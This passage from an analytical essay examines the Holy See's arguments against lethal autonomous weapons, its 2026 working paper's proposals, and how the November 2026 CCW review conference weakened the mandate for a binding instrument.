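Balestrero's appeal to a growing "conscience publique", which does not depend on any theory of the mind, echoes the Martens clause. The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed the clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under it, people in situations that no treaty covers are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The preamble to the CCW repeats the clause, so Balestrero was invoking a standard that his audience's governments had already accepted.

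Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. Some read it strongly, as making any weapon that public conscience rejects already unlawful. Others read it more weakly, as a guide to interpreting other rules and a reminder that an act is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not find a complete ban on them. Balestrero's request for a new treaty fits the weaker reading, since a treaty would be less urgent if lethal autonomous weapons were already illegal.

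Showing what the public conscience demands is also difficult. Balestrero pointed to conferences, whose participants are mostly diplomats, experts and campaigners. Owuamanam cites a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, adopted by 164 votes to 6 in December 2025. That is better evidence of concern, but the votes were cast by governments, and supporting the resolution does not amount to supporting a ban. Public opinion could shift if the weapons proved to spare civilians.

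### Two Catholic views of military AI

Craig Douglas Albert, a Catholic professor of security studies at Augusta University in Georgia, answered Leo's encyclical in July 2026 with *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026). He agrees with the pope that nobody should use fully autonomous weapons, but disagrees about military AI that is less autonomous. He thinks AI can help soldiers identify targets, notice when civilians approach and estimate collateral damage. He fears that if democracies gave up such tools, they would leave vulnerable people exposed to less scrupulous adversaries. He also rejects Leo's statement that just war theory, the Church's traditional test of when war is justified, is "now outdated".

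Albert admits that there is not enough evidence that AI reduces civilian deaths, and that the wars in Gaza and Iran support Leo's warning. He wants enforceable law on meaningful human control, auditability and accountability, testing, legal review, and democratic oversight, and he wants Congress to make funding depend on compliance. He complains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them. Balestrero makes a similar complaint about the GGE draft.

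The main difficulty for Albert's position is his own warning that people under time pressure may approve strikes mechanically and will struggle to catch an error made earlier in the process. An officer who accepts a computer's proposals in this way has hardly made a decision in Francis's sense. The objection to autonomous weapons therefore also applies to some of the AI-assisted systems that Albert defends, unless his safeguards give officers the time and information to disagree.

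Owuamanam wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons if they are designed to target people or if nobody can reliably predict their effects, and strictly regulates the rest. Part of his case is about justice, because states that build these weapons can kill without risking their own soldiers, and he expects Africans to be among the targets. He compares this with the Maxim gun, an early machine gun that British forces used in 1893 against men with spears and shields. This argument supports restraint, but it also applies to piloted jets, and cheap drones may sometimes help the weaker side.

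He also draws on African traditions, including *Ubuntu*, in which relationships make a person who they are. A machine that processes someone as an isolated unit leaves out these relationships. His argument still depends on a view of the person, but these traditions show that the view is not only Catholic or European. *Machines must never decide over life and death* (Nass, 2026) defends a ban on the more familiar ground that a machine has neither conscience nor understanding of human dignity.

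### Error and escalation

The Holy See also has practical objections that do not depend on the arguments above. In March 2024, Balestrero warned about hidden bias in training data. The 2026 working paper warns that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and set off "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation", according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

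Error and escalation call for different remedies. Better data and testing could reduce misidentification, but escalation could happen even if every weapon worked as its designers intended. For example, if two rival states guarded their border with weapons programmed to return fire within a second, one stray shot could start a battle before any officer understood what had happened. Greater accuracy would not prevent this, but slower responses or an agreement between the two governments might.

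These practical objections depend on facts, so evidence could weaken them. They are good reasons for a moratorium, which would give states time to find out whether the dangers are manageable, but they support a permanent ban only if the dangers persist. The objection in principle would justify a permanent ban, but mainly on weapons that kill people. It hardly applies to an automatic system that shoots down unmanned missiles. The practical objections still apply to such a system, because it might mistake an airliner for a missile.

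## What became of the Holy See's proposals in November 2026?

On 30 October 2026, seventeen days before the Seventh Review Conference opened, Pope Leo XIV encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva "to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". He was addressing a meeting on AI organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican bioethics body. The Vatican published the speech in Italian as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*. The English wording here comes from *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026).

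Leo made the appeal in the third of his five points, which was that people must keep control of decisions about life, liberty and the use of force. He mentioned lists of suspects and border-control databases as well as weapons, because they too can reduce a person to data. His last point was that many of the ethical principles for AI were already known, but the world lacked international bodies able to put them into practice through shared standards and independent oversight.

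Leo made no exceptions to the ban, but he asked only for steps towards it and did not mention a treaty or a moratorium. In August, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had been more specific. In a joint statement that Silverman quotes, they urged states to use the conference to move to negotiations on a legally binding instrument. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting people autonomously.

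### The Holy See's working paper

The Holy See made its detailed proposals in a working paper for the conference, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10. Payne (2026), in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*, gives its date as 19 November, the fourth day of a five-day meeting. According to InfoVaticana, the Holy See started from the final report that the GGE had adopted on 3 September, and argued that the time had come to turn the group's accumulated knowledge into a concrete framework. It made five requests:

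1. an immediate moratorium on developing and using LAWS;
2. a legally binding instrument;
3. a prohibition on LAWS that target people or can be expected to kill or injure people by accident;
4. regulation of all other LAWS;
5. an international organisation for AI.

The fifth request revives the 2021 proposal for an organisation, apparently giving it a larger role. Putzer's organisation was to help states exchange scientific information for peaceful purposes, while InfoVaticana describes the new one as supervising the development of these systems. If that summary is accurate, the Holy See has begun to answer who would check that governments were observing a moratorium, which Balestrero left open in 2024. But a supervisor would need the power to inspect laboratories and software, and InfoVaticana doesn't mention such a power.

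The paper also warns of runaway escalation between opposing algorithms, Catholic Culture reports. The proposed prohibition would not remove this danger, because two rival systems that fired only at each other's unmanned aircraft could still start a war. The rules for weapons it does not cover would therefore have to address escalation.

Some of the paper concerns AI that only advises a human operator. PCH24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026) reports a warning that people who rely too heavily on automated assessments may lose their independent judgement, even where formal supervision exists. The Holy See wanted identifiable people to answer for each decision. According to Payne, it also argued that peacekeeping and reconstruction depend partly on how the two sides conducted the war. The mission had raised a similar concern in 2015, that war between machines would leave less room for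 reconciliation.

No source names Balestrero as the paper's author, though his mission published it on its website and parts of it resemble things he has said. The complaint about the use of battlefields as testing grounds appears in his August 2024 speech, and the objection to prioritizing speed and efficiency appears in his July 2026 statement. But anyone drafting for the mission could have reused those lines. No text of a statement by Balestrero at the conference is available.

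### Which weapons would the prohibition cover?

Catholic Culture quotes the Holy See in English as calling for a moratorium on LAWS with "a clear and specific prohibition" on weapons that "target human beings" and weapons that "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties" when armies use them. This wording makes the prohibition part of the moratorium, while InfoVaticana places it in the treaty. InfoVaticana's reading makes more sense, because a moratorium on all LAWS would already cover the ones that target people.

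The first case is an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles. It does not target human beings, and on a warship far from other vessels it is unlikely to hurt anyone by accident. If an army installs the same gun in a city, shells and pieces of missile will fall on the streets, and over a long war they will probably kill someone. The prohibition does not apply if "can be expected to" means that a casualty is likely each time the gun fires, but if it means that a casualty is likely sooner or later, the gun is banned, even though the missiles would have killed many more people.

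In such cases, humanitarian law weighs civilian harm against military gain. The Holy See's wording contains no such comparison and refers to "human" rather than civilian casualties.

The moratorium raises a separate problem for the gun because it would stop the use of all LAWS, whereas the treaty would ban some and regulate the rest. If missile defences count as LAWS, a city under attack would have to switch off its guns while diplomats negotiated a treaty that might well permit them. The Holy See can avoid this by adopting the narrower definition that several governments prefer. WFIN's *Holy See urges ‘moratorium’ on development of autonomous killing weapons* described the moratorium Balestrero requested in 2024 as covering weapons "designed to kill without human decision-making", which would leave the gun out, but that is the reporter's description and not the Holy See's definition.

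A drone that attacks crewed tanks is the hardest of the three cases. Its software looks for the shape and heat of a vehicle, so on a narrow reading it targets an object. But whoever launches it knows that the three or four soldiers inside will probably die. Those deaths would not be accidental, so the second half of the prohibition does not cover them either. The narrow reading would therefore allow this drone, even though it would ban one that was likely to kill a passer-by accidentally.

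This is hard to reconcile with the Holy See's view that no machine may decide to take a human life. A broader reading, which treats an attack on a crewed tank as an attack on its crew, would fit that view better. But it would also rule out autonomous attacks on crewed warships and aircraft. Some governments that would accept a ban on targeting individuals would probably reject one that broad.

The prohibition clearly covers a drone that selects individual people, such as one that searches a village for anyone carrying a rifle. It also seems to cover a drone that carries a photograph of one enemy commander and attacks when it recognises his face. An officer chose the victim, but the software decides that the man in front of the camera is the man in the photograph. If the drone sends its camera image to an officer who must approve the attack, it is no longer a LAWS and the prohibition does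 not apply, even if the officer looks for only a second. The Holy See's warning about relying on automated assessments applies well to this officer, but none of the accounts of the paper presents it as part of the prohibition.

The 2026 wording is more definite than Balestrero's request of August 2024, which left states to work out what to ban, mainly by asking which systems were incompatible with existing law. A drone that attacked only enemy soldiers and never made a mistake might have passed his legal test but would fail the new one. In 2022, the Holy See's New York mission had already asked for a ban on LAWS that target people. The 2026 words about accidental casualties go further than that request.

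### How the conference weakened the mandate

The conference began badly, with Russia blocking the agenda on the Monday, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war for Lex International, plainly wanted a treaty. Most delegations did too, with 98 states in favour at midweek, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The CCW has 128 parties, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, so about three-quarters of them were in favour if all 98 states were parties.

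The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a deadline of one year. Løvold describes how the wording changed over the following days.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
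| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The most important change was from "protocol" to "instrument", because a protocol to the CCW binds the states that join it, while an instrument could be just a political declaration. By two in the morning, the majority had given up its demand for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", Løvold reports, and both were removed. The parties adopted the remaining text on 21 November.

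Russia's reported reason was procedural. The head of its delegation said that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, which some delegates took to be a tactic. Whether or not it was sincere, the position was effective, because other governments could have answered an argument about the weapons themselves but could respond to missing instructions only by removing more words from the text.

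The United States also opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report that Ziegler excerpts. Løvold blames both countries for weakening the text but does not explain the American position. The emphasis on codifying existing law may have come from the United States, since the draft articles it had earlier sponsored with Britain and others had a similar emphasis, but Løvold does not report who proposed it.

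The Swiss foreign ministry, in a press release that Ziegler reproduces, called the mandate "a significant step forward". Switzerland had some stake in the result, since its ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the mandate an "empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years.

The Swiss have a point, though a small one, because the GGE's task until November was to formulate elements of an instrument, and the parties have now agreed to draft the instrument itself. But any of them can still block the draft or insist that it not be legally binding. Tegmark's forecast of long discussions therefore looks more likely to be right, unless Russia and the United States change their positions.

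### What the Holy See obtained

The Holy See's general request to turn the experts' work into a framework came closest to succeeding. The parties agreed to draft an instrument but did not agree that it should be binding. They also removed the reference to prohibitions, so the new mandate gives no support to a ban on weapons that target people, although a delegation could still propose one during the drafting. The instrument could also regulate other systems, and the Swiss ministry says the instrument's purpose is to regulate the use of LAWS.

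None of the drafts that Løvold describes includes a moratorium, so governments remain free to develop and use the weapons while they discuss them, which the Holy See had hoped to prevent. He also does not mention an international organisation for AI. That proposal was always awkward for this conference, because the CCW deals with particular conventional weapons and the organisation would have a much wider scope.

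It is debatable whether the parties took Leo's "concrete steps". The decision to draft an instrument is a step, but after the last round of deletions, it is hard to describe as a step towards a ban.

No account of the outcome credits the Holy See with influencing it, and the most detailed, Løvold's, does not mention the Holy See. AsiaOne's *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), published as the conference opened, lists Leo, Guterres and advocacy groups among those who presented the issue as an existential debate. This is evidence that journalists noticed the pope's appeal, but not that it changed any government's position.

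The timing also makes a large effect less likely. The working paper is dated 19 November, and by that evening the main parts of the proposal to negotiate a protocol were already in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. The Holy See may have circulated its ideas earlier or argued for them in the closed meetings. Even so, most delegations already wanted a binding instrument, and the Holy See needed to persuade the few that did not.

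Three days after the conference ended, Balestrero gave his talk on preventive peace. He listed "the erosion of multilateralism" and "the rule of law displaced by the rule of the strongest" among things that did not look to him like the ingredients of peace. Catholic Culture does not report that he mentioned the conference or autonomous weapons.
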